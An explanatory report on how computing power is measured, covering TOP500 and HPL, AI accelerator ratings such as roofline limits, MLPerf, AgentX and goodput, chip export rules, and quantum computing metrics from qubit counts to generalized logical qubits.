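In 2012 the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois declined to submit its new machine, Blue Waters, to the TOP500, where it would probably have ranked near the top. The centre had bought it to sustain a petaflop on real scientific programs. Its managers argued that an HPL score did not show how well a machine would do this, and that chasing rank led to poor choices of hardware. The Next Platform (2025) reported that the centre still does not submit to the list, nor do China's national laboratories, even when they run HPL to check a new machine.

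### The organisers' defence

The organisers agree that nobody should choose a machine by its rank. TOP500's *About* criticises politicians for treating the rank as valid for every application, and advises centres to test machines on their own programs. But the same page defends using a single benchmark as the easiest way to start competition between manufacturers, countries and sites. These positions are in tension, because that competition gives centres a reason to choose machines for their benchmark scores.

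The organisers make a stronger case for HPL as a measuring instrument. It runs on almost any design, and in 2016 it covered at least two to three times as many machines as any alternative. JUPITER Booster, fifth on the list, still has no result on HPCG, one of those alternatives. Anyone can check an HPL answer by substituting it into the equations, which takes far less work than solving them. HPL runs fastest when the problem fills the memory of the whole machine, so operators have little to gain from testing a smaller one. The machine also has to run for hours without failing. The organisers recall many new systems that were too unstable to finish, and a list based on theoretical peak speeds would have ranked them anyway.

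Their last argument is continuity, since they say Linpack has handled machines across 12 orders of magnitude in speed. The list itself spans a little less than ten, from 0.4 gigaflops for last place in 1993 to LineShine's 2.198 exaflops, which is still a very wide range for one test. The larger figure presumably includes slower computers that never made the list.

The critics are therefore right about buying a machine or judging a country's scientific capacity, and the organisers concede most of this. HPL is still, as the organisers say, a good acceptance test, and it gives a consistent record of how fast the listed machines do dense arithmetic. That record can be used to measure the world's computing power only if the list also includes most of the world's large computers.

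### Machines missing from the list

TOP500 (2026) announced that the November 2026 edition had 27 new systems, or 5.4% of the total. This was by a wide margin the fewest ever, down from 45 a year earlier. The ten leading machines had not changed since June, and the combined speed of all 500 had risen only 4.4%, to 19.57 exaflops.

Meanwhile, companies were buying more computing hardware than ever. Estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, cited by 翁, put installed AI computing at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit that rates each chip against Nvidia's H100. The amount added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Five large American cloud companies controlled about 71% of the total at the end of 2025. The TOP500's organisers also say growth has moved to "AI factories".

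Microsoft's Eagle, which is on the list, allows a rough comparison of the two totals. It has 14,400 H100s and scores 561 petaflops on HPL, about 39 teraflops a chip. At that rate, half a million H100s would equal all 500 listed machines together, and the world has at least thirty times as many H100-equivalents. The true ratio on HPL would be lower, because Epoch AI's H100-equivalent reflects the low-precision arithmetic of AI, and many AI chips are slow at the 64-bit arithmetic HPL uses. Some other AI clusters are also on the list. Even so, most of the world's large-scale computing must be missing from it.

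Companies have little reason to submit results. An HPL run takes much tuning and then ties up the whole machine for hours, and a company that sells AI services gains no customers from its rank. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) says the test has become a distraction for privately held clusters.

Secrecy also makes the list incomplete. China had 18 systems on the November list and the United States had 163, but insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China was known to have several exascale-class machines it had not submitted. LineShine dates from 2025, according to Meuer and colleagues, but entered the list in June 2026. It accounted for 59% of that edition's rise in total speed, so part of the rise reflects when its owners decided to report it.

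### Extrapolating the curve

Extrapolating from the TOP500 list's earlier growth would have greatly overestimated its later performance, although the organisers call the list "an exceptionally reliable tool for forecasting developments in performance". The combined speed of the 500 machines rose from 1.17 teraflops in June 1993 to 672 petaflops in November 2016, an increase of 76% a year. Extending that trend for ten more years would have predicted about 190 exaflops for November 2026. The actual total was 19.57 exaflops, about a tenth of the forecast, because growth had slowed to 40% a year.

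The list's total rose 31% in the year to November 2026, with almost all of the increase in the first six months. A forecaster who started from this recent growth and took the list as a sample of the world's computers would wrongly conclude that growth in computing power was slowing sharply. Companies were adding AI hardware faster every quarter. By the rough conversion from Eagle, installed AI chips would amount to several hundred exaflops, so the old trend line may have underestimated the world's computing power even though it overestimated the list's total.

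Machines missing from the list only partly explain its slowdown. According to HPCwire's *ISC 2024 Takeaways* (2024), Strohmaier dated the start of the slowdown to 2017, before the present boom in AI data centres, and said that nobody should expect a ten-exaflop system by 2030. If the top HPL score keeps growing at its average rate since 2016, 37% a year, it will reach about 8 exaflops in late 2030, which is consistent with his forecast. The list's performance curve is still useful evidence about the large scientific machines that public laboratories buy.

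To estimate the world's total computing power, a forecaster has to count chips, including those in data centres that never run HPL. This covers far more hardware than the TOP500 list, but it adds up the speeds that manufacturers quote, whereas HPL scores are measured on working machines.

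## AI chips rated by peak arithmetic or by work delivered

Most AI models run on accelerators, chips that do thousands of multiplications and additions at once. Manufacturers advertise them by peak FLOP/s, and forecasters add up the same figure when they count the world's chips.

Peak FLOP/s is a reasonable guide to how quickly a chip can train a model. It is a much worse guide to inference speed, because a chip generating text often spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

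### Precision and sparsity

The data sheet for Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, lists peak speeds of about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and 3,960 trillion on 8-bit numbers "with sparsity".

The first doubling comes from lower precision. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits, so a chip can process more of them at once. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so developers have to round a model's weights to fit. The gain is real if the model's answers stay as good after rounding.

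The second doubling assumes that two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The chip skips the zeros, and the rating counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. Few developers prepare their models this way, so most users will never reach that speed.

An advertiser can show an eightfold gain between two chips that are equally fast under the same conditions by comparing the new chip's 4-bit speed with sparsity to the old chip's 16-bit speed without it. Actual gains from lower precision tend to be smaller. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports training a large Llama model 2.7 times as fast by doubling the scale of the system and using a 4-bit number format. If doubling the number of chips doubled the speed, each chip became only about 35% faster, although 4-bit arithmetic is nominally twice as fast as 8-bit.

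### The roofline rule

In 2009 Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published a simple rule for how fast a program can run on a given chip:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second the chip can read from its main memory. Operations per byte is how much arithmetic the program does with each byte it reads. On a graph, attainable speed rises with operations per byte until it levels off at the chip's peak, which is why the rule is called the roofline.

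A hypothetical chip has a peak of 1,000 trillion operations a second and can read 4 terabytes (4 trillion bytes) a second from memory. A language model writes one token at a time, and in the simplest designs the chip must read every weight for each token. For each one-byte (8-bit) weight, the chip does two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Reading 4 trillion weights a second, it can do at most 8 trillion operations a second, or 0.8% of its peak.

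The usual remedy is batching, which means serving many users at once so that the chip can use each weight for all of them after reading it a single time. With 125 users it does 250 operations per byte and reaches its peak. If the model has 100 billion weights, the results are:

| Simultaneous users | Operations per byte | Share of peak | Tokens a second, total | Tokens a second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
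| 1 | 2 | 0.8% | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 20 | 8% | 400 | 40 |
| 125 | 250 | 100% | 5,000 | 40 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 100% | 5,000 | 10 |

Doubling the chip's peak FLOP/s would not speed up text generation for one user or for ten. Doubling its memory bandwidth would double the speed in both cases, and so would switching to 4-bit weights, because the chip would have half as many bytes to read. Lower precision therefore helps even when some of the chip's arithmetic units are idle.

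These figures leave out reads of the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the whole conversation so far. The model reads this cache again for every new token. Each user has a separate cache, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache read per token. If each cache takes up 5 gigabytes, the chip must read 100 gigabytes of weights and 625 gigabytes of caches to write one token for each of 125 users. Its total output then falls from 5,000 tokens a second to about 690. That much data also wouldn't fit in one chip's memory, so operators have to spread it over several chips, and the links between them become another limit.

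*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, differ widely in how much memory bandwidth and capacity they need per unit of arithmetic. A chatbot and an agent that operates a computer may therefore run best on different hardware.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI released an index that rates chips by how much inference they can do. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index models how each type of chip would handle the same work and expresses the result in units of Nvidia's GB300, a successor to the H100.

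A GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on the agent workloads in the index but only 2.5 times its 8-bit FLOP/s, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Links between chips explain part of the difference. Nvidia sells the same generation of chip in closely connected groups of 72 and in groups of eight, and each chip in the larger group is rated at about 1.9 times the capacity of one in the smaller group.

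The 25-fold figure is a modelled estimate for one kind of work. It would probably be smaller for short conversations, which need less memory, and it is of little use for judging training performance. *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports a measured 20-fold lead over the H100's generation on AA-AgentPerf, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. Both ratios are far above 2.5, but they are only roughly comparable with each other, because AA-AgentPerf's main score is the number of agents served per megawatt, while the index rates single chips.

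Software is harder to account for. The company doubleAI says in *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) that its optimised code tripled the peak output of Nvidia's older B200 chips compared with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and that the B200s then beat every comparable published result for the newer GB300. If so, better code can raise output as much as a new generation of chips does, and any index of hardware has to assume some standard of software.

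### How fast the world's capacity is growing

Most estimates of the world's AI computing capacity are based on arithmetic. By that measure, Epoch AI estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, roughly tripling in 2025, and that Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of it. Quarterly additions are now growing 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than at the start of the boom. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the 2023 growth rate at about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

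Counting chips or electrical power gives lower growth rates than measuring computing power. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second, but their combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew around fourfold a year because newer chips do more computation per watt.

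In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) combined the new index with data on chip sales and found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, the headline metric, grew 2.6-fold. The headline metric understates progress here because the new chips had better memory and links, which let each unit of arithmetic support about 77% more agent work.

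Some of that extra growth may be temporary. By the index, a GB300 does about ten times as much agent work per unit of arithmetic as an H100, so the average work per unit rises as new chips become a larger share of the total. Once they make up most of it, the two measures will grow at similar rates, unless the next generations also do more work per unit of arithmetic.

The choice of measure affects predictions of shortages. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Estimating supply from arithmetic alone would make such a gap look wider than it is.

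### MLPerf and the full curve

MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is the best-known family of AI hardware benchmarks. MLPerf Training measures how quickly a system trains a model to a set accuracy. MLPerf Inference tests trained models in several scenarios. The "offline" scenario lets a system process requests in any order, while the "server" and "interactive" scenarios limit how long a user may wait.

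The test scenario can greatly change the score. Nvidia lists 2.49 million tokens a second for the DeepSeek-R1 model offline, 1.56 million as a server and 0.25 million in interactive use. These results come from several entries, so differences in the number of chips may explain some of the tenfold gap. On another model, GPT-OSS-120B, the server result is slightly higher than the offline one, which would be odd if the same system had produced both.

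Manufacturers also choose which results to submit and promote. The Decoder observed that AMD's comparisons with Nvidia covered only the models and scenarios AMD had entered, and that AMD had no counterpart to Nvidia's results with 288 chips. In the same round, Nvidia promoted a 2.7-fold gain from software alone, while AMD promoted a 3.1-fold gain from a new chip design, so the two figures measure different things.

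MLCommons designed a newer benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, to test a service through the interface that customers' programs use. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* says the benchmark can measure any service that has an API. The consortium released a demonstration version in March 2026, with entries from AMD, Intel, Google, Krai and Nvidia. MLCommons (2026) accepts new results on a rolling basis, so companies don't have to wait for the next round.

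Version 1.0 followed in November 2026. It uses coding and office tasks in which an agent makes many requests in a row, and records each system's speed at different loads. During the speed runs, the benchmark compares the agent's actions with reference answers (Nvidia, 2026). A separate test on real software bugs checks whether a faster system still solves problems just as well.

The results for Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, show why one speed is not enough:

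| Simultaneous requests | Tokens a second, total | Tokens a second, per request | 90% of first tokens arrive within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,024 | 41,414 | 40 | 4.7 seconds |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 seconds |

The top and bottom rows come from Nexithon Technologies. The middle row, for 32 chips running the Kimi K3 model, comes from Nvidia and appears to lie on the same curve. The third column is the total divided by the number of requests. MLPerf's own average of the speed each user experiences is somewhat higher for the middle row, at 50 tokens a second.

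Between the top and bottom rows, total output rises 61-fold, mostly because of batching, while the speed of each request falls by four-fifths. The last increase, from 1,024 requests to 1,536, adds 18% to total output but doubles the delay before the first token, which makes it a poor choice when users are waiting.

A company summarising documents overnight would choose the bottom row, while a programmer watching an agent work would want a row much nearer the top. When two systems' curves cross, each is faster for some customers. Press releases usually give the highest total. CoreWeave, which rents out AI hardware, advertised 441,740 tokens a second from an earlier version of the benchmark. It reached that total by serving 16,384 simultaneous requests at about 27 tokens a second each.

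Buyers who need a single number can use goodput, the number of requests per second that a system finishes within set time limits. If 90% of first tokens must arrive within five seconds, the Vera Rubin system meets this limit with 1,024 requests but misses it with 1,536, even though its total output is higher with 1,536. Goodput depends on the limits, but the buyer chooses them.

### InferenceX and AgentX

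A speed test is only as realistic as the requests it sends. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, runs a public benchmark, InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX), which it repeats continually because software for serving models changes often. The benchmark's early tests used requests of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) call fixed-length requests an inaccurate way to measure today's workloads, which increasingly consist of long sessions with coding agents.

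Their replacement, AgentX, replays sessions that users of Anthropic's Claude Code chose to share. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* explains that the published data omit the users' text and code but keep each request's length, timing and overlap with earlier requests. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first dataset came from 393 sessions, and that the median request had about 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. That is about 320 input tokens per output token, compared with eight in the older test.

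Such long inputs make it valuable to save earlier computation. In AgentX, more than 95% of the input has already appeared in the session, so a system that still has the KV cache can avoid processing it again. WEKA, which sells storage, and the cloud company Nebius tested this by running 512 coding sessions on eight Nvidia chips, first with only the chips' own memory and then with extra storage for old caches. The chips' peak FLOP/s was the same in both runs, but Nexithon Technologies reports that the system produced 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour with the extra storage. The share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%.

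Developers have already used AgentX to guide more than 70 changes to open-source serving software, according to Quilici and colleagues, who say most of the improvements carry over to ordinary traffic. Optimizing for a benchmark makes it a less reliable measure (Goodhart's law), but this does less harm when the benchmark closely resembles the work. However, the way agents are used is changing quickly, so a recording of 393 sessions from one coding tool will gradually become less representative.

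A faster system doesn't necessarily complete more tasks. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* distinguishes tests like AgentX, which measure how well the hardware and software serve an agent's requests, from tests of whether the agent completes its task. If a system generates tokens twice as fast but the agent needs three times as many, generating them takes longer.

### Tokens per watt and per dollar

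Companies short of electricity care most about output per watt. Nvidia says that Vera Rubin delivers over ten times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GB300 if each user must get at least 50 tokens a second. The comparison uses these two MLPerf runs:

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 | |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 | |
| Tokens a second | 41,414 | 2,210 | 19 |
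| Tokens a second per chip | 1,294 | 46 | 28 |
| Tokens a second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 | 11 |

The same two runs can support a claim of 11-fold, 19-fold or 28-fold progress. The gain per kilowatt is the smallest because the newer system is assigned about two and a half times as much power per chip. When Nvidia published the comparison, MLCommons had verified the GB300 run, but the Vera Rubin run was still provisional. When Nvidia instead compares the two systems at the same number of requests, the gain per kilowatt is five- to tenfold, depending on the model.

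Nvidia had announced a larger number three months earlier. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Koparkar (2026) reported up to 30 times the output per megawatt and up to 35 times lower token costs, based on the company's own measurements of coding agents. "Up to" refers to the most favourable point on the curve. The MLPerf figure is the better starting point for a buyer because the test has published rules and a stated minimum speed, though Nvidia still chose which two runs to compare.

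Rankings by cost can differ from rankings by speed. Nexithon Technologies cites figures from Amazon's cloud business in which Nvidia's H200 has the highest output of four chips but delivers about a quarter fewer tokens per dollar than the slower L40S. Tom's Hardware notes that fast responses cost more to provide than high total output, so a cost per million tokens means little without the response speed.

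Amazon's Trainium3 chip appeared on AgentX in November 2026. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reported that it also delivered up to 2.28 times the GB300's performance per dollar, while the GB300 produced its first token sooner. Chen, Shan and Gao's *AWS Challenger* (2026) concludes more cautiously that Trainium3 and Google's chips match or sometimes beat the GB300 on the cost of generating tokens. The comparison was a preview and did not include Nvidia's Vera Rubin.

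Chipmakers also help decide what counts as progress. Nvidia was a leading force in defining MLPerf Endpoints, according to The Decoder, and Forkast reports that it helped develop AA-AgentPerf. This involvement is a reason to look at several measures, particularly when a company ranks first on a test it helped write. It doesn't make the tests wrong, and Artificial Analysis has a good argument for counting agents per megawatt when power is scarce.

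### Export rules and the H20

The US government also judged chips by their arithmetic when, in October 2023, it tightened its limits on the AI chips that companies could sell to China without a licence. The main measure was "total processing performance", which multiplied a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number. This cancelled the apparent gain from using shorter numbers, and the rule did not count gains from sparsity. A second measure divided the score by the chip's area, but neither measure took account of memory.

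Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with much less arithmetic than an H100 and somewhat more memory. The roofline rule shows what this meant for generating text with 8-bit weights:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations a second, trillions | 1,979 | 296 |
| Total processing performance (main limit 4,800) | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 3.35 | 4.0 |
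| Attainable speed with 1 user, trillions | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Attainable speed with 300 users, trillions | 1,979 | 296 |

The H20 had 15% of the H100's score under the rule but was 19% faster for a single user. Ignoring the KV cache, the H20 stayed ahead up to about 44 simultaneous users. With long conversations, it would stay ahead at higher numbers of users, because more of the work would depend on memory.

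If the aim was to slow the training of large models, the rule used a sensible measure, since training does a lot of arithmetic per byte and the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast. The rule did much less to restrict the use of models. The distinction between training and use has also become less clear, because developers now train models partly by having them write long answers, which is inference, and rewarding the good ones.

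Rating chips by peak arithmetic also distorts estimates of national computing power. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the AI computing capacity delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Any count based on arithmetic counts an H20 as less than a sixth of an H100, so it understates how many users China's H20s can serve.

In April 2025, the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 and for other chips that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. It agreed to grant licences that July. In January 2026, it eased its policy on more powerful chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second.

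## Counting qubits in quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which may be single ions or tiny superconducting circuits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a combination of the two. A group of qubits can be in a combination of every possible pattern of 0s and 1s, although measuring the group yields only one pattern. A gate is an operation that changes one qubit or links two. Programmers arrange gates into sequences called circuits, in which wrong answers tend to cancel out before the final measurement.

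For years, companies announced new machines by their number of physical qubits, the ions or circuits in the device. That number limits how large a problem fits in the machine, but it doesn't measure how long the machine can compute before an error spoils the result. If each gate works 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, a run of 1,000 gates has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of finishing without an error. A run of 10,000 gates will almost never do so, however many qubits the machine has.

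### Condor and Heron

In December 2023 IBM introduced Condor, a 1,121-qubit chip that performed only about as well as its earlier 433-qubit chip, according to IBM's *The hardware and software for the era of quantum utility is here* (2023). In the same announcement, IBM introduced Heron, a 133-qubit chip that it rated three to five times better than its 127-qubit Eagle and chose as the basis for its later machines. Heron's error rate was a fifth of Condor's, according to Live Science's *Scientists just built a massive 1,000-qubit quantum chip*. If the error rate per gate were, for example, 0.2% on Heron and 1% on Condor, a run of 500 gates would be free of error 37% of the time on Heron and less than 1% of the time on Condor.

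Gate error rates can also make a machine look more reliable than it is. *Helios* (Ransford, Allman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average error of 0.079% for two-qubit gates on Helios, a 98-qubit computer that the company Quantinuum built from trapped ions. But qubits also pick up errors while they wait, and *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even* (2026) puts the effective error per two-qubit gate in full circuits at about 0.20%. In a run with 1,000 two-qubit gates, the chance of finishing without an error would be 45% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one.

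### Quantum volume

Quantum volume, which IBM promoted, tests the whole machine. The machine runs random circuits on n qubits, with n layers of two-qubit operations between randomly chosen pairs. An ordinary computer calculates how likely each possible output is and marks the likelier half. A perfect quantum computer would produce a marked output about 85% of the time, and random guessing would do so 50% of the time. The machine passes if it produces marked outputs more than two-thirds of the time, and its quantum volume is 2ⁿ for the largest n at which it passes.

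Qubits that are too unreliable to use don't raise a machine's score on this measure. A circuit of size n has about n²/2 two-qubit operations, and to pass, a machine needs roughly a 48% chance of completing them all without error. With an error rate of 1% per operation, the largest passing size is 12, even if the machine has 1,000 qubits. With an error rate of 0.1%, it is 38.

In the same example, cutting errors tenfold raises the quantum volume from 4,096 to about 275 billion, which makes the improvement look like a 67-million-fold one. The test also becomes impractical as machines improve, because each extra qubit doubles the computation an ordinary computer needs to check the answers. The test's circuits have only as many layers as qubits, while useful programs need far more operations per qubit.

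*Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) proposes a replacement called QUOPS. A machine's score is the number of operations in the largest random circuit that it runs with a quality of at least 61%, where two-qubit gates count double. The number of operations must be between the square and the cube of the number of qubits in the circuit. To check the result without simulating the circuit, testers run circuits that undo their own work, so they know the correct final state in advance.

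| Machine | Physical qubits | Qubits in the best circuit | QUOPS score | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's ibm_boston | 156 | 6 | 204 | 310,000 |
| Google's Willow | 105 | 6 | 216 | 20,000,000 |
| Quantinuum's Helios | 98 | 16 | 1,504 | 303 |
| Quantinuum's H2-1 | 56 | 12 | 1,320 | 353 |

The machine with the most qubits has the lowest score. Quantinuum's machines can bring any two of their ion qubits together, while the superconducting qubits of IBM and Google sit in a fixed grid, where linking distant ones takes extra gates. The superconducting machines are faster, however, and Google's Willow performs operations about 66,000 times as fast as Quantinuum's Helios. Some of the benchmark's authors work for Quantinuum, which is a reason to look at the speed column as well as the score.

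Proctor and colleagues calculate that a quantum computer without error correction can score at most about 1/(2ε), where ε is its gate error rate. At an error rate of 0.1%, the limit is 500, or about 330 if the qubits are arranged on a grid, and adding qubits does not raise it. They estimate that breaking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, would require a score of 250 million. No plausible improvement in gates alone would close that gap.

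### Error correction on Willow

Error correction combines many physical qubits into one more reliable logical qubit. In the surface code, the most common scheme for superconducting chips, some qubits hold the data and others repeatedly check whether neighbouring data qubits still agree. These checks show where an error has probably occurred without reading the stored information, which would destroy it. An ordinary computer then works out the correction.

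The extra qubits introduce errors of their own, so the scheme helps only if physical error rates are below a threshold. Above it, a larger code performs worse than a smaller one. Acharya, Aghababaie-Beni and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, showed that error rates on Google's Willow chip are below the threshold. They built codes of three sizes. Physicists describe a code's size by its "distance" d, and a code of distance d uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits.

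| Distance | Physical qubits | Logical error per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | about 0.65% |
| 5 | 49 | about 0.31% |
| 7 | 97 (plus 4 helpers) | 0.143% |
| 27 (projected) | 1,457 | about 0.0001% |

Each step up in code distance cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14 on average. (The values for distances 3 and 5 are calculated from that average.) The largest code preserved information 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit. Willow was unremarkable by qubit count, the headline metric, with less than a tenth as many qubits as Condor, but it showed that adding qubits could finally make a machine more reliable.

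In the projected row, one logical qubit that fails about once in a million cycles would require nearly 1,500 of Willow's qubits. Better physical qubits would help far more than additional ones. Acharya and colleagues estimate that halving the physical error rate would cut the logical error at distance 27 by a factor of about 10,000. Their experiment stored information but did not compute with it. In a simpler code that they used to look for rare faults, bursts of errors occurred about once an hour, for reasons they did not understand.

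### What counts as a logical qubit

Logical qubits have since become a headline metric too, and counting them can mislead just as counting physical qubits did. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, credits an experiment by IBM and the University of Chicago with 70 "error corrected" logical qubits. But the experiment's paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), describes a code that detects errors so that the researchers can discard the affected runs. Discarding runs becomes impractical for long programs, because almost every run would contain an error.

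The experiment was still a substantial advance. The researchers derived a lower bound of 0.349 on the fidelity of their hardest circuits (how closely the final state matched the intended one). Google Quantum AI's *Willow Spec Sheet* (2024) gives an estimated fidelity of 0.001 for the best-known demonstration on Willow, which Google said would take a supercomputer 10²⁵ years. The circuits differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

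Infleqtion, which builds computers from neutral atoms, reported 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) points out that the company's code has distance 2, which is too small to correct an error. Quantinuum and JPMorganChase used 97 physical qubits to make 12 logical ones and ran known quantum algorithms on them. *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (Quantum.world, 2026) reports that they did not establish fault tolerance for the whole computation, which would require that no single fault can spread into an error the code cannot correct.

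The most accurate of these results involves far fewer logical qubits. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Potter, 2026) reports that the logical error rate fell to about five in a million in tests on Helios. Each step up in code distance cut the error rate about 12-fold, compared with 2.14-fold on Willow. If that factor holds for larger codes, Helios's successors will need many fewer physical qubits per logical qubit.

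Even so, computing with logical qubits currently makes Helios less capable. Proctor and colleagues ran their benchmark on it with a small fault-tolerant code and got a score of 40, compared with 1,504 for the bare physical qubits. Every logical gate takes many physical ones, and a small code does not remove enough errors to compensate. They chose the code for simplicity, so 40 is not the best Helios could do with logical qubits.

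### A smaller machine for the same task

RSA-2048 encryption is secure as long as nobody can find the two prime factors of a number 2,048 bits long. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could do this efficiently, and the task has since become a standard target in quantum computing.

Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer would take 20 million noisy qubits and 8 hours. Gidney (2025) lowered the qubit estimate to under a million. Both estimates assume the same hardware, a grid of qubits with gate errors of 0.1% and an error-correction cycle of one microsecond. A forecaster who tracked only hardware improvements would have missed this 20-fold reduction in the number of qubits needed.

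The savings came from better algorithms and denser storage. The 2019 method needed about 6,200 logical qubits. Gidney's newer method needs 1,399 because it does much of the arithmetic approximately, in small pieces. It also packs idle logical qubits more tightly and uses less space to prepare the special states that some gates consume.

Comparing only the number of qubits exaggerates the improvement, however, because the new method is slower. The old method used 20 million qubits for 8 hours, or 160 million qubit-hours, while the new one uses a million qubits for a week, or 168 million. Both new figures are upper limits, so the true total is somewhat lower, but most of the reduction in qubits comes from running the machine for longer. This is still useful to a code-breaker, since building a machine with 20 million qubits is much harder than waiting a few days.

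### Generalized logical qubits

Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, tried to correct for both the number and the quality of qubits. Their measure, the generalized logical qubit (GLQ), estimates how many high-quality logical qubits a machine could support. It allows fractions, so it can also rate machines that are too small for even one:

GLQs = N / [4 × log(√10 × p / p_L) / log(p_th / p) + 1]²

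N is the number of physical qubits and p is the error rate of two-qubit gates. The threshold p_th is 1%, and p_L is the acceptable logical error rate, which Sevilla and Riedel set at 10⁻¹⁸. The squared bracket is the number of physical qubits needed for each logical one. For p = 0.1% it is (4 × 15.5 / 1 + 1)² = 63² = 3,969. Applied to the machines above, the formula gives:

| Machine | Physical qubits | Gate error | Physical qubits per GLQ | GLQs |
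|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow, error-correction chip | 105 | 0.33% | about 18,000 | 0.006 |
| Willow, second chip | 105 | 0.14% | about 5,500 | 0.019 |
| Helios | 98 | 0.079% | about 3,200 | 0.030 |
| RSA-2048 machine, 2025 estimate | 1 million | 0.1% | 3,969 | 252 |
| RSA-2048 machine, 2019 estimate | 20 million | 0.1% | 3,969 | 5,039 |

Sevilla and Riedel collected data on 52 systems from 2003 to mid-2020, but only 12 had error rates low enough for the formula to work. Because this series was so short, they instead took 39 data points for superconducting machines, fitted one exponential trend to the record qubit counts and another to the record error rates, and combined the two. They considered this optimistic, partly because the two records may belong to different machines. Across all technologies, they found that machines with more qubits tended to have higher error rates, as Condor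 later did.

| Milestone | 5% chance by | Median | 95% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GLQ (proof-of-concept fault tolerance) | early 2026 | early 2030 | early 2033 |
| 4,100 GLQs (breaking RSA-2048) | mid-2039 | early 2050 | mid-2058 |

They tested the method by fitting it to earlier data and predicting later records. By their count, nine of ten results fell within the 90% range, but this is weak support because the ranges were very wide. The narrowest range for 2019 ran from 0.0013 to 0.08 GLQs, a factor of about 60.

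Hardware has since fallen behind the median forecast as measured in GLQs. The 2019 record in the forecast's data was 0.0063. Steady exponential growth from there to 1 in early 2030 would have reached about 0.09 by December 2024, when Google published the specifications of its two Willow chips. Those chips reached between a fifteenth and a fifth of that. A year later, the same path would have reached 0.13, and Helios, which is not a superconducting machine, had less than a quarter of that.

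Yet the milestone that 1 GLQ was meant to represent has arguably already been reached. Rehman (2026), in *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*, reports that the company has run a universal fault-tolerant computation on Helios, meaning one that uses a set of gates sufficient for any quantum program. The mismatch arises mainly because GLQ requires a logical error rate of 10⁻¹⁸, which suits computations of about a trillion steps but is far stricter than a proof of concept needs. If p_L is instead five in a million, the rate in Potter's tests, the formula gives Helios 0.84 logical qubits. The formula therefore works fairly well, but 1 GLQ was a poor proxy for the milestone.

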